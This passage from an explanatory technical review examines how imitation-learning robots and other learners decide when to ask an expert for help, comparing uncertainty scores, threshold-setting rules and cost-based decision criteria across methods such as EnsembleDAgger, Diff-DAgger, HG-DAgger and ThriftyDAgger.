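DropoutDAgger needs only one network but must run it N times at every step. Its larger drawback is that the expert must also supply an action at every step, because the rule compares the learner's action with the expert's. The method protects the robot during training but doesn't reduce the expert's work.

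Both DropoutDAgger experiments used programs as experts. On a simulated runner called HalfCheetah, the learner and expert together scored as well as the expert alone, while the other versions of DAgger lost some reward by letting the learner act. On its own, the learner improved about as fast as it did under those versions. In the second experiment, a simulated car had to leave a room 100 metres wide through a 20-metre exit. The learner had only noisy distance readings, while the expert knew the car's exact position. DropoutDAgger was again safe, and its learner did best.

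Menda and colleagues chose τ and p by grid search. A third setting is the share of units to switch off, which they set to 5 per cent. Raising it to 10 per cent seemed to make the values of τ and p matter less. With a small τ or a large p, the learner hardly ever acts, and its performance falls to that of behaviour cloning.

### Disagreement among several networks

An ensemble uses the same idea as RCMP, but with several whole networks trained separately on the same task instead of several final layers. The networks here propose actions rather than estimate values.

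Suppose five networks each propose a steering angle, in degrees, and the learner asks when the variance is above 10:

| State | Proposed angles | Average | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar bend | 4, 5, 5, 5, 6 | 5 | 0.4 |
| Mattress on the road | −10, 2, 5, 12, 16 | 5 | 80.8 |

The average angle is the same in both states, so the learner can't tell them apart from the average alone. It uses the variance to decide when to ask, so it steers round the bend by itself and asks the expert for help with the mattress.

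Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer (2018), in *EnsembleDAgger*, combine this variance with SafeDAgger's measure of error. The learner acts only if

variance ≤ χ and (average action − expert's action)² ≤ τ

The two conditions are called the doubt rule and the discrepancy rule. Like DropoutDAgger, the full method needs the expert's action at every step. Only the doubt rule can be used to decide when to ask, because it doesn't need the expert's action.

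The doubt rule was also more useful than the discrepancy rule. In a simulated task of balancing a pendulum, Menda and colleagues adjusted both thresholds so that each rule let the learner act in the same share of states. Under the doubt rule, these states were close to the demonstrations, while under the discrepancy rule they were scattered wherever the learner and expert happened to agree, and many were dangerous. On HalfCheetah, they tried five values of each threshold and measured each setting 100 times. For the same loss in the joint score of learner and expert, the doubt rule produced a better learner. Using both rules was always safer, but it improved the learner at only one of the five settings, and only slightly. The experts were again programs.

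The time needed to train and run an ensemble grows roughly in proportion to the number of networks in it. Dropout is faster to train but probably gives a worse score. When Menda and colleagues fitted a wavy curve to eight points, the ensemble's uncertainty looked more like a Gaussian process's than dropout's did, although they judged this only by eye.

They give no method for choosing χ and τ, a gap that HG-DAgger later addressed on real vehicles. They also assume that unfamiliar states are the dangerous ones, and admit that this fails where the expert must often pass close to danger to do the task. Cai and colleagues show a mismatch between unfamiliarity and danger in a driving simulator, where the variance stayed low when the car in front swerved suddenly but triggered a request on a bend the learner could already handle.

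### A fork with two good routes

Suppose the road forks around a traffic island and the expert has taken each side about equally often. Two of the five networks propose −20 degrees and three propose +20. The variance is 384, nearly five times as high as for the mattress, so the learner asks the expert. But all five proposals are safe, and only their average, 4 degrees, leads into the island.

This happens when each network learns one route. The simple networks in EnsembleDAgger learn to minimise squared error, which at an even fork means a steering angle of zero. If all five learn this angle, their variance is close to zero and the car drives into the island without asking for help, as it would with a Gaussian process. Menda and colleagues rule out both problems by assuming that the expert mostly takes one action in each state.

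More recent policies don't need that assumption. A diffusion policy starts with random numbers and removes the noise from them in steps until they form a sequence of actions. Different starting numbers can lead to different routes, so one network can learn the routes on both sides of the island and produce one of them each time. An ensemble of such networks will often disagree at the fork, even though each network has learned how to get around the island.

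### The training loss as a warning

Lee, Kang and Kuo (2024), in *Diff-DAgger*, get an uncertainty score from a single diffusion policy. During training, the program adds a known amount of noise to a demonstrated action sequence, and the network learns to predict what it must remove. The squared error of this prediction is the training loss. Diff-DAgger calculates the same loss while the robot works:

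1. The policy generates a sequence of actions for the current state.
2. The program adds fresh noise to that sequence many times (512 in the experiments) and averages the network's errors in removing it.
3. It compares the average with the losses on the training data. If it is higher than a share α of them, the step counts as a warning.
4. After K warnings in a row, the expert takes over and finishes the task.

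At a fork, the training data includes both routes, so the network can denoise either one and the loss stays low. Its errors are larger in states unlike the training data.

The second number, K, reduces false alarms. With α = 0.99, about 1 per cent of familiar steps produce a warning. If warnings were independent, a 100-step task would have a 63 per cent chance of at least one warning, but only about a 1 per cent chance of two in a row. In practice, warnings tend to cluster, so the benefit is smaller.

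To test whether the score predicts failure, Lee and colleagues trained policies that succeeded about half the time and let each attempt a simulated task 100 times without help. They recorded whether the robot would have asked:

| Task | Diff-DAgger: asked when failing | Diff-DAgger: silent when succeeding | Ensemble: asked when failing | Ensemble: silent when succeeding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stacking cubes | 88% | 77% | 81% | 31% |
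| Pushing a block, one expert | 83% | 92% | 100% | 11% |
| Pushing a block, two experts | 100% | 52% | 29% | 90% |
| Plugging in a charger | 68% | 82% | 22% | 27% |

With two experts, one tended to turn the block clockwise and the other anticlockwise. The ensemble missed 71 per cent of the failures, even though such disagreement might be expected to make it ask too often. According to Lee and colleagues, this was probably because its threshold also came from the training data. The forks in that data have high variance, so they raise the threshold. In the road example, a threshold high enough to allow the fork's score of 384 would also allow the mattress's score of 80.8. Depending on how the designer sets the threshold, a fork can therefore make a learner ask needlessly or keep it from asking when it needs help.

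Diff-DAgger's result in the same row was good, but the robot would also have asked for help in nearly half of its successful attempts. Lee and colleagues set α to 0.9 for this task and 0.99 for the others, and K to 1 or 2. These settings are easier to carry from task to task than a raw loss, but the researchers still had to change them.

The data collected this way also produced better policies. With camera images, the charger policy succeeded 84 per cent of the time, compared with 49 per cent for behaviour cloning and 37 per cent for the ensemble, all trained on the same number of demonstrations. The experts in these simulations were programs, but a person taught two real-world tasks. Diff-DAgger succeeded in 16 of 20 trials at stacking and 19 of 20 at putting bread in a toaster, compared with 12 and 16 for behaviour cloning. The ensemble wasn't tested on these two tasks. On the pushing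 task, a full round of training, threshold setting and running took about an eighth of the time needed for five diffusion policies.

Researchers have tried many other signals. *ASKDAGGER* (Luijkx, Ajanovic and colleagues, 2025) lists some, including a network's error in reconstructing its own input and estimates of how likely the task is to succeed.

### Vision-language-action models

The networks in SafeDAgger and EnsembleDAgger were small enough to train several times. A vision-language-action model can have billions of weights and has to produce movements many times a minute, so the computation and time needed for a score matter more.

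Some of these models report a confidence, which is useful if it is calibrated. *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) considers a robot calibrated if, for example, it succeeds on 80 per cent of the attempts for which it reports 80 per cent confidence. The models tested fell short of this standard. Two simple corrections are to average the confidence over several wordings of the same instruction and to rescale it separately for each part of the action. If the confidence were calibrated, a threshold of 80 per cent would mean that the robot asks for help whenever its chance of failure is above one in five.

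Karli and colleagues worked with π0-FAST, a model that outputs movements as a string of tokens, as a chatbot does with text. They calculated four measures of uncertainty from each token's probabilities. A small additional network uses these measures for the whole string to predict whether the robot needs help. Like SafeDAgger's safety policy, it learns from examples of trouble, but a person had to label every step of the robot's attempts by whether the planned movement would advance the task.

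On 160 attempts at kitchen tasks with a real arm, this network classified 88.7 per cent of steps correctly, compared with 48.4 per cent for a single threshold on average uncertainty. The gap partly reflects how Karli and colleagues set the threshold, which was to miss at most a fifth of the steps that needed help. It caught 82 per cent of them, slightly more than the network's 78 per cent. The extra network's main benefit was fewer needless interruptions for the expert, as 80 per cent of its requests were necessary, compared with 32 per cent of the threshold's.

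The network's performance depends heavily on its training labels. When it learned only from whether each whole attempt succeeded, which is much easier to record, it detected 18.5 per cent of the steps that needed help. All the methods also did worse when the objects were new or in new places.

Most current models produce their movements by flow matching, a close relative of diffusion, so Diff-DAgger's loss applies to them too. But Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues (2026), in *VLA-FAIL*, found the loss too slow to compute in real time on two such models, with 0.9 billion and 3.6 billion weights, and had to calculate it afterwards on recordings. The delay matters because a robot that pauses to compute can drift into a state it has never encountered.

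Two proposed scores add almost no computation. One measures how far the model's internal features are from those in its training data, taking into account how much each feature normally varies. The other measures how much the robot's successive plans differ where they overlap. The robot might plan 50 movements, carry out 10 and plan again, so the remaining 40 movements of the old plan can be compared with the new one. If the plans keep differing, the robot is probably in trouble. One change of plan is normal, so the program averages the differences over time.

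An alarm goes off if either score passes its threshold. Seligmann and colleagues tested this on six real tasks, with about 80 attempts per policy. Their measure runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of failures caught with the share of alarms that are correct, across all possible thresholds. With the larger model, combining the two scores gave 0.63 on a task with cups, where Diff-DAgger's loss got 0.51, and 0.81 on a task with blocks, where the loss got 0.85. So the scores perform well for how little compute they take. But because the measure covers every threshold, it doesn't show whether the two thresholds they chose were good.

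*The Geometry of Flow-Matching Uncertainty* (2026) also aims for a score that adds no overhead. On the robot model GR00T-N1.7, the score's rate of catching failures hardly changed with the number of steps the model used to produce a movement, so there is one less setting to tune.

Römer, Seeliger and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies*, return to ensembles and deal with the fork directly. A flow-matching model turns noise into an action by repeatedly calculating a velocity, which is the direction and speed at which to change the half-finished action. Römer and colleagues compare these velocities across a small ensemble instead of comparing finished actions. At a fork, a half-finished action that leans left gets a push to the left from every network that knows both routes, so their velocities agree. In an unfamiliar state, the networks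 push in different directions. For two networks, the score is roughly

average over the steps of [s / (1 − s)] × |v₁ − v₂|²

where v₁ and v₂ are the two velocities at the same half-finished action, and s runs from 0 for pure noise to 1 for a finished action. The weight makes disagreement count for more as the action nears completion.

This score was 8 percentage points more accurate overall at detecting failures than existing methods. Before the robot started work, Römer and colleagues also used the score to decide which demonstrations to request, choosing the tasks and starting positions with the highest scores. Across three real tasks, the average success rate rose from 39 to 47 per cent with the same number of demonstrations. The robot only has to rank its options here, as Maeda's arm did when choosing among its 10 objects, so it needs a budget of demonstrations but no threshold on the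 score.

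## Why a fixed threshold is hard to choose

A deployed learner needs both an uncertainty score and a threshold for deciding when to ask for help. If it asks at the wrong times, the threshold may be too high or too low, which can be fixed by moving it. But the score may also rank states badly, giving low uncertainty where the learner is about to make a mistake, and moving the threshold doesn't correct the ranking.

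### Bad rankings and bad cuts

Suppose a driving program makes 1,000 decisions and would get 50 of them wrong if it never asked for help. If its uncertainty score ranked decisions perfectly, those 50 would have the highest scores. A threshold just below them would produce 50 requests, all useful, and a designer who first set it too low or too high could fix the problem by moving it. A real score ranks some errors below correct decisions, so no threshold can catch every error without also producing needless requests.

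Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, study the same problem in classifiers that may decline to answer. They measure how far a classifier's accuracy on the cases it answers falls short of what a perfect ranking would give. If a is the share of all cases the classifier gets right and r is the share it answers, a perfect ranking gives an accuracy of 1 when r is at most a, and a/r when r is larger. With a perfect ranking, the driving program could therefore act alone in 950 of its 1,000 decisions without error.

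They attribute the shortfall to label noise, a model too simple for the task, bad ranking, chance variation in limited data, and practical faults such as a change in conditions after training. They also show why calibrating a classifier after training, a common repair, does little to fix bad ranking. Calibration usually passes the classifier's confidence scores through an increasing function so that they match how often it is right, which changes the scores but rarely their order.

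Suppose the learner estimates a 2 per cent chance of error in each of 400 states and is wrong in 4 of them. Calibration lowers the estimate to 1 per cent, which is correct on average. But the 4 errors still have the same score as the 396 correct decisions, so with any threshold the learner asks for help in all 400 states or in none. Errors made with low uncertainty, like these, are called confident errors. In Rabanser and Papernot's experiments, only calibration methods that also used features of the input much improved the ranking of decisions by uncertainty.

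A confidence score can separate right answers from wrong ones well but be poorly calibrated, or the reverse. *How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?* tested more than ten ways of estimating confidence on 347,496 reasoning traces from six language models and found a persistent trade-off between these two properties.

### A cost rule for one decision

Suppose a request costs c, an error costs L in the same units, and the learner's own action is wrong with probability p. If the expert is always right, asking costs c. Acting costs L with probability p and nothing otherwise, so it costs pL on average. Asking is cheaper when pL > c, which gives the rule

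ask if p > c/L

If a request carries a loss of 1 and an error a loss of 20, the learner should ask when its chance of error is above 5 per cent. If an error carries a loss of 200, it should ask when that chance is above 0.5 per cent. These thresholds come from the comparison of expected losses at the start of the report, with the expert's own loss set to zero. The comparison is a form of Chow's 1970 rule for when a classifier should decline to answer.

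The learner needs to know only which side of the threshold p is on, as *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out. If declining costs a fifth as much as an error, the classifier answers when its chance of being right is above 0.8, and it makes no difference whether that chance is 0.88 or 0.96. The score doesn't have to be a probability. *A Connection Between Learning to Reject and Bhattacharyya Divergences* (2025) proves that a threshold on a certain ratio of probability densities can reproduce the decisions of Chow's rule, whatever the cost of declining. But c/L is the right threshold only for a probability, so for any other score the designer has to find the equivalent threshold by experiment.

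When errors are more serious, it is also harder to tell which side of the threshold the chance of error falls on. At L = 200, the learner has to distinguish a 0.3 per cent chance of error from a 0.7 per cent chance. A learner that is wrong 0.7 per cent of the time has a better than one-in-three chance of making no mistakes in 140 decisions, so a short test can't separate the two.

The rule depends on several assumptions that learners often violate:

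- **The probability is calibrated.** Suppose L is 20 and the learner puts its chance of error at 2 per cent when it is really 8 per cent. It acts, at an average cost of 1.6, when asking would have cost 1. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) notes that these probabilities are difficult to estimate with deep neural networks. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) calls exact knowledge of them impossible in practice, and replaces the costs with two limits on how often the classifier may decline. The designer then has to choose those limits.
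- **The expert is correct.** If the expert is wrong with probability q, and an expert's error costs as much as the learner's, the learner should ask when p > q + c/L. With q at 2 per cent, the cut rises from 5 to 7 per cent at L = 20, but from 0.5 to 2.5 per cent at L = 200. The expert's mistakes therefore shift the cut most, in proportion, when errors are expensive.
- **The answer has no later benefit.** If an answer also saves an amount b by preventing future errors, the learner should ask when p > (c − b)/L. Early in training b may be larger than c, and then the learner should ask everywhere, as Chernova and Veloso's learner does at first. As the learner improves, b shrinks and the cut should rise, but nobody knows b in advance.

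The rule also treats an error as a single event with a fixed loss, L. A wrong steering angle can lead to more errors, as it does for a cloned policy, so L should include the loss from those later errors. L also varies from state to state, and a single threshold for the whole drive doesn't account for that.

### Two thresholds and 1,000 decisions

Suppose the driving program's designer is choosing between two thresholds, A and B. B is stricter, so it produces more requests. Each request carries a penalty of 1.

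| | Threshold A | Threshold B |
|---|---|---|
| Errors caught, out of 50 | 45 | 49 |
| Needless requests | 95 | 380 |
| Total requests | 140 | 429 |
| Errors missed | 5 | 1 |
| Total cost if an error costs 20 | 240 | 449 |
| Total cost if an error costs 200 | 1,140 | 629 |

Threshold A catches 90 per cent of errors (its sensitivity) and leaves alone 90 per cent of correct decisions (its specificity). Threshold B has a sensitivity of 98 per cent and a specificity of 60 per cent. Which is better depends on the cost of an error. A costs little more than half as much as B if an error costs 20, but nearly twice as much if an error costs 200. At 200, A costs even more than asking about all 1,000 decisions.

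Moving from A to B adds 289 requests and catches 4 more errors, so the two thresholds are equally good when an error is as bad as about 72 requests. About 1.4 per cent of the extra requests prevent an error. That is below the cut of 5 per cent for L = 20 and above the cut of 0.5 per cent for L = 200, so the totals agree with the cost rule. A designer who picks A implicitly treats an error as less bad than about 72 requests. Few of the experiments in earlier sections give a value for L.

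The first 140 requests catch 45 errors, and the next 289 catch only 4. *Cost of postselection in decision theory* (2015) describes the same diminishing returns under Chow's rule, where the error rate falls more and more slowly as the rejection rate rises.

The example also shows that a better score and a better threshold are both worth having. With a perfect ranking, the total would be 50 at either value of L. At L = 20, the imperfect ranking adds 190 to that even with the threshold that gives the lower total, and picking the wrong threshold adds another 209.

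The better choice can also change as the learner improves. Suppose that after more training it would get only 5 of 1,000 decisions wrong, and each threshold keeps its sensitivity and specificity. At L = 200, the total loss is now about 204 for A and about 423 for B. The order has reversed even though L is the same, because B still interrupts the expert about 400 times when there are very few errors left to catch.

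### When scores change during training

The uncertainty score also changes as the learner retrains. A Gaussian process's variance depends on a length scale that the designer can at least look up, but a neural network's score can rise or fall for no obvious reason. Nuttall shows how much this matters by comparing three scores within RCMP, the method that asks for help when several estimates of the action values disagree.

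The scores were the variance across an ensemble, the variance under dropout, and the output of a variance network. A variance network predicts each action value together with how widely it expects that value to vary, so it measures noise in the task more than lack of data. The learner could receive 2,000 pieces of advice from a trained program. In Cartpole, where it had to balance a pole on a moving cart for up to 200 steps, all three scores had the same threshold of 0.3:

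| Score | Advice used by episode 30 | Advice used by episode 100 | Steps balanced at episode 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble | 1 | 1,653 | 51 |
| Dropout | 2,000 | 2,000 | 30 |
| Variance network | 262 | 409 | 165 |
| No advice | – | – | 49 |

With the same threshold, one learner had used its whole budget by episode 30 and another had asked once. The dropout score kept rising and never fell below 0.3 after episode 15, even though the learner later solved the task. Without a budget, the learner would have kept asking for help with a task it could already do. By episode 100, every learner, including the one without advice, balanced the pole for nearly all 200 steps, so the advice affected only how quickly they learned.

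The variance network did best in Cartpole, but that may be because the value 0.3 suited it, not because it ranked states best. Nuttall also varied the budget and found that the variance network did better with little advice, while dropout seemed the best choice with a very large budget. Across the four tasks tested, the variance network was significantly better than both other methods in two and roughly matched the ensemble in the other two. Dropout had the lowest total reward in all four.

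The thresholds also differed between tasks by a factor of up to 320. They were 0.05 for swinging up a two-part pendulum, 0.3 for Cartpole, 0.7 for Mountain Car and 16 for landing a simulated spacecraft.

Nuttall's remedy is an adaptive threshold that depends on the rank of the current score instead of its size. The learner asks when the score is higher than a certain share of its recent scores. This share starts at 75 per cent. It rises by 5 percentage points when the latest episode went at least as well as the recent average, so a learner that improves steadily asks less and less. Otherwise the share falls by 5 points.

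The adaptive threshold had a higher total reward than the fixed one in 7 of the 12 combinations of score and task, though many of the differences were small compared with the variation between runs. Matching a tuned threshold without tuning for each task is an advantage. With dropout in Cartpole, the adaptive threshold also reduced the advice by a third. But the rule has its own settings, including the starting share, its upper and lower limits, the size of each step, and how many recent scores and episodes to keep. Nuttall used the same limits and steps throughout and didn't report what happens when they change. In a task where results vary by luck, some episodes will always fall below the recent average, so the share may keep moving up and down after learning has finished.

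Nuttall also tested calibration by checking how often the true return fell within the range each method predicted. None of the three methods was well calibrated for action values, and they mostly underestimated the uncertainty. In the spacecraft task, the variance network's calibration error was about five times the ensemble's, yet the two learners performed about equally well. Nuttall suggests that calibration may matter less for advice than expected. That is plausible when the threshold is found by search, because then only the order of the scores matters. Calibration would matter a great deal to someone setting the threshold at c/L.

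### What tuning costs

A designer can find a good threshold by trying many, but the trials use up the expert's help, which the threshold is supposed to save. For each score in each task, Nuttall tried 24 combinations of threshold and one other setting and trained 15 learners with each, a total of 360 training runs. If every run used 2,000 pieces of advice, the expert would answer 720,000 requests. A trained program can do that easily, but a person who took five seconds per request would need 1,000 hours.

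Counting the errors that a lax threshold misses also requires either letting the learner make them or having an expert check its decisions before it acts.

Rare errors make the search slower still. As Rabanser and Papernot note, the noise in a threshold estimated from n examples shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so halving the noise takes four times as many examples. Threshold B misses an average of 1 error per 1,000 decisions, but in any given 1,000 it has a 37 per cent chance of missing none. To be 95 per cent sure that a threshold misses fewer than 1 error per 1,000 decisions, the expert would need to check about 3,000 decisions and find no missed errors. The learner would have been confident in most of these decisions, so the expert would be checking cases they were supposed to be able to ignore.

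### Errors that nobody sees

Once the learner is at work, the expert sees only the requests. With threshold A, about two-thirds of the 140 requests are needless, and the expert notices each needless one. The 5 missed errors are among the 860 decisions the learner makes alone, and nobody notices an error there unless it causes something obvious, such as a collision. The expert therefore has plenty of evidence that the learner asks too often and almost none that it asks too rarely, and will probably want to change the threshold so that the learner asks less often, even when errors are serious.

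Random checks can correct this bias, but only slowly. If the expert checks 5 per cent of the decisions that the learner made alone, that is 43 checks for every 1,000 decisions, and they will find an average of 0.25 errors. At that rate, the learner would have to go through about 4,000 decisions for the expert to find one error.

In the ask-or-act loop, the learner adds an example only when it asks, so it also never receives the correct action for a state where it is confidently wrong. Retraining on the other examples may happen to fix the mistake, or may make the learner more confident in it. This is why Chernova and Veloso's driving program still needed the teacher's corrections after it had stopped asking.

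### Reward against request rate

A researcher who only wants to know which score is better doesn't need to choose a threshold. The usual method is to try thresholds across the whole range and plot the reward from each against the request rate. If one score gives more reward than another at every request rate, it is better, however serious an error is. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) used this method for a learner that pursues the wrong goal. It left out the burden of a request because that varies so much between people and applications.

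The learner played CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps through a level to reach a coin. During training the coin was always at the far right. In the test levels it could be anywhere, and the learner tended to ignore it and run to the right-hand wall. This is called goal misgeneralization, in which a learner still plays skilfully but pursues a goal that matched the real one only in training. The expert was a second program trained on the changed levels. When the learner asked for help, the expert chose the learner's next action, and the learner didn't retrain on the answer.

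Trinh and colleagues set the thresholds at percentiles of the learner's scores in training. With a threshold at the 20th percentile of confidence, for example, the learner asked whenever it was less confident than in four-fifths of its training steps. They tested five scores based on the learner's choice of action, including the probability of its preferred action and how evenly it spread probability over all the actions. Each experiment used 1,000 levels.

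Each percentile produced a request rate very close to its own value, so with the threshold at the 20th percentile, the learner asked for help on about 20 per cent of steps. This makes the request rate easy to control, but it also suggests that the learner was, overall, about as confident in the changed levels as in training, which is a bad sign. If it had been less confident, more than 20 per cent of its steps would have fallen below the threshold.

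With all five scores, the learner got more coins than it did without help, even when it rarely asked, and no score did significantly better than the others. But the learner mostly asked at the right-hand wall, after it had passed the coin, and hardly ever when it met the coin in the middle of the level. The expert's advice therefore usually came too late to stop it from missing the coin.

Trinh and colleagues then tried scoring how unusual each observation was, using Deep SVDD. This method trains a network to place familiar observations inside the smallest possible sphere and scores a new one by its distance from the centre. It did clearly better than the action-based scores when applied to the learner's internal features, but only slightly better when applied to the raw image, possibly because the coin takes up so few pixels.

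Trinh and colleagues also tested a learner that asked for help at random with a fixed probability. It did significantly better than all five action-based scores and about as well as the observation-based ones. They suspect that it did well because it asked throughout the level, including before it reached the coin. Comparing a score with random requests at the same rate shows whether the score identifies good moments to ask, whereas every score would have looked useful in a comparison with no help. In the driving example, 140 random requests would catch about 7 of the 50 errors, while threshold A catches 45.

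Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2025) note in *Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild* that most studies of uncertainty in language models also use measures that don't depend on a threshold, although real use brings further challenges. A curve can show that one score is better than another, but whoever deploys the learner still has to pick a point on it. If two curves cross, as Nuttall's results at different budgets suggest they can, which score is better depends on how much help the expert can give.

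### Rehearsing with a weaker learner

Choosing a threshold is even harder when the expert isn't available until after training. *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) studies this case, in which a learner has mastered its training tasks and will face harder or unfamiliar ones with an expert to help. The final version of the work, *YRC-Bench* (Danesh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), calls this problem YRC-0, where YRC stands for yielding and requesting control.

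One way to choose the threshold without a real expert is to simulate asking for help on the training tasks. The learner acts as the expert, since it already does these tasks well, and a deliberately weakened version of it acts as the learner. In the robot-arm tasks, for example, the weakened version had trained on 10 demonstrations instead of 100. The program collects the weakened version's confidence scores, tries thresholds at every tenth percentile of those scores from 0 to 100, and keeps the one that works best in the simulation.

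The weak version has to do about as badly on the training tasks as the real learner will do on the new ones. The designer therefore has to estimate how well the learner will do on the new tasks and decide how much to weaken the weak version. Danesh and colleagues accepted a weak version if its score on the training tasks was at most five times the learner's score on the new tasks and at most half the learner's score on the training tasks. They left out several environments where they couldn't meet these conditions, and in many of those the rehearsal had worked poorly.

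Danesh and colleagues also had to set a penalty for each request, which they made α times the expert's average reward per step. If the expert earns 10 points in 200 steps, that average is 0.05, so the learner loses 0.02 points per request when α is 0.4. When α is 1, a learner that always asks ends up with about zero. They tested each method at six values of α and combined the results into one number. This is fair when nobody knows the true penalty, but the method with the best combined result may not be the best at a particular penalty.

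The study compared 23 methods in 19 environments, including grid mazes, video games and simulated robot-arm tasks. No method came first in more than three environments. Methods that used the rehearsal came first in 14, but one of these methods asked at random with a tuned probability, and it beat more complicated methods in several environments. Scores based on the learner's action probabilities did significantly better than Deep SVDD in 10 environments, but Deep SVDD had done better in CoinRun in the earlier study, so neither kind of score seems reliably better.

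Danesh and colleagues tested the two faults separately. They first chose the threshold under the real test conditions, with the real expert, instead of in rehearsal. This made little difference in most environments, though CoinRun was one of the exceptions. They then replaced the rule for asking with a neural network trained on the test tasks with the expert, but still used the rehearsal to choose among versions of the network. This change improved performance substantially in 10 of the 19 environments. Most of the loss in those 10 therefore came from relying on a single threshold on a single score, and a better threshold would have recovered little of it.

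Simple thresholds came close to the best achievable result in three environments. One was a grid with lava, where a wrong step is fatal. Danesh and colleagues suggest that this clearly separates confident moves from uncertain ones. In the robot-arm tasks, every network trained on the test tasks outperformed every threshold.

### When the score misses the danger

Trinh and colleagues investigated why the CoinRun learner failed to ask for help at the coin. They trained two networks on the changed levels to decide at each step whether the learner or the expert should act. These networks had access to the test levels and the expert, so they show what is possible but are not practical methods. Both did far better than asking at random or based on any of the scores, and better than the expert playing alone.

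One network received the raw image and asked for help on 11.4 per cent of steps when the coin was in view and never when it wasn't. The other received only the learner's internal features and asked on 6.1 per cent of steps with the coin in view and 13.4 per cent without it, mostly near ledges. Many coins in the training levels were on ledges, so asking near ledges worked well and the network didn't need to detect a coin.

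Trinh and colleagues conclude that the learner's features probably don't represent the coin. In training, running to the right always led to the reward, so the learner didn't need to detect what was there. If the features are the same with and without the coin, any score computed from them is the same too. The learner will then ask for help in both cases or in neither, whatever threshold the designer chooses.

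The image contains the coin, but Deep SVDD scores any difference from the training images, whether or not it is important. A new background can change far more pixels than a misplaced coin. To pick out the coin, the learner needs some information about what matters in the task, which the image-based network got by training with the expert. Danesh and colleagues found that networks of this kind did better with the raw observations than with only the learner's internal information in 15 of the 19 environments. This suggests that a learner trained only to act alone doesn't develop a good signal of when it needs help.

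Something similar happens with much more capable systems. In *HiL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Elfeki, Trinh and colleagues (2026) tested AI models on programming tasks with missing or ambiguous instructions. The models solved 75 to 89 per cent of the tasks when given all the information, but only 4 to 24 per cent when they had to notice for themselves that something was missing. The researchers report that reinforcement learning can close this gap, so models can learn to recognise when they need to ask.

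## Thresholds set from interventions, request budgets and target success rates

Some designers still set thresholds by trial and error, despite the effort. In one of the comparison methods that Jiang and colleagues built in 2026, a robot asks for help when its predicted progress alone is below 0.2 and its predicted outcome with help is above 0.2. They chose both thresholds using validation runs.

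The expert's ordinary work with the learner also provides information that can be used to set the threshold. HG-DAgger uses the moments when a person takes over, ThriftyDAgger uses the share of steps on which the person is willing to be asked for help, and ASkDAgger uses the person's judgments of the learner's planned actions.

### Doubt at the moment of takeover

EnsembleDAgger came with no method for choosing its variance threshold. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018), in *HG-DAgger*, get one from a person who supervises the learner and takes the wheel whenever they think it is in danger. The learner is an ensemble of networks that each propose a steering angle and a speed. Its uncertainty score, called doubt, is

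d = √(v₁² + v₂²)

where v₁ is the variance of the proposed angles and v₂ the variance of the proposed speeds. The program records the doubt at every takeover, and the threshold is the average of the last quarter of these records.

Suppose the person takes over eight times, when the learner's doubt is 0.9, 0.7, 0.8, 0.6, 0.5, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. The threshold is the average of the last quarter of these values, 0.4 and 0.2, which is 0.3. The average leaves out the early takeovers because they corrected a learner with much less training, whose doubt may have meant something different. Kelly and colleagues chose a quarter as a compromise between using many takeovers and using only the relevant ones.

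The learner's task was to weave between stationary cars on a two-lane road. It began with 10,000 examples of a person's driving and received up to 2,000 more in each of five rounds. Kelly and colleagues then started the finished learner in simulated states on either side of the threshold and let it drive alone:

| Doubt at the start | Collisions per km | Road departures per km | Average length of a departure |
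|---|---|---|---|
| Below the threshold | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.6 seconds |
| Above the threshold | 7.5 | 12.1 | 3.7 seconds |

The threshold clearly separated safer states from more dangerous ones. The contrast may be somewhat exaggerated, because the starting positions covered a 12-metre-wide strip around a 6-metre-wide road. Some of the high-doubt starts were probably already off the road.

A second test used a learner trained on a real car. Kelly and colleagues divided the area around the car into small cells and checked whether the cells with low doubt were the ones free of obstacles. Over 40 random layouts, the threshold set from the takeovers was close to the best possible on every measure they tried. In the layout they show in detail, a slightly higher threshold marked dangerous areas as safe, and a slightly lower one marked safe areas as dangerous.

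There is much less evidence from driving on an actual road. Over about a kilometre of driving per method, the HG-DAgger learner had no collisions or road departures, the DAgger learner had one of each, and the cloned policy had one collision and six departures. Kelly and colleagues treat these results only as a reason for further tests.

HG-DAgger uses its threshold only to describe the finished learner, not to request help. Kelly and colleagues suggest that the threshold could later trigger a switch to a more cautious controller, but they didn't test this, so their experiments don't show how many needless requests the threshold would cause.

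A threshold set by averaging misses some cases, as do Chernova and Veloso's thresholds for each decision boundary. In the example, the last takeover happened at a doubt of 0.2, so a learner with a threshold of 0.3 would have driven on. The records also leave out the learner's doubt while the person was happy to let it drive. If doubt is usually 0.4 on an empty road, a threshold of 0.3 would make the learner ask there all the time.

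### Choosing how often the learner asks

Most people don't know how much variance to tolerate, but they may know how often they can be interrupted. In *ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021), the user chooses α, the share of steps on which the learner should call for help, and the program computes the thresholds from it.

ThriftyDAgger has two uncertainty scores. Novelty is the variance among the actions of five networks. Risk is the estimated chance that the learner will fail from here:

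risk = 1 − Q(s, a)

Q(s, a) is the action value when the reward is 1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere. With a discount factor of 0.9999, it is close to the probability of reaching the goal. Risk is meant to identify difficult states that variance misses because they are familiar, such as those that occur while lowering a ring over a peg.

The learner asks when

novelty > δ or risk > β

Both thresholds are quantiles of scores from all the states the learner has visited. A share α of the novelty scores exceed δ, and the same share of the risk scores exceed β. The program recalculates both thresholds after every episode. With 1,000 visited states and α at 0.01, the 10 highest novelty scores exceed δ and the 10 highest risk scores exceed β. Either score can trigger a request, so between 10 and 20 of those states would trigger one.

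As in LazyDAgger, the learner must pass a stricter test to regain control than to keep it. Its proposed action must be close to the expert's, and the risk must be below its median. Interventions therefore tend to be long, and α limits how often they occur but not how long they last.

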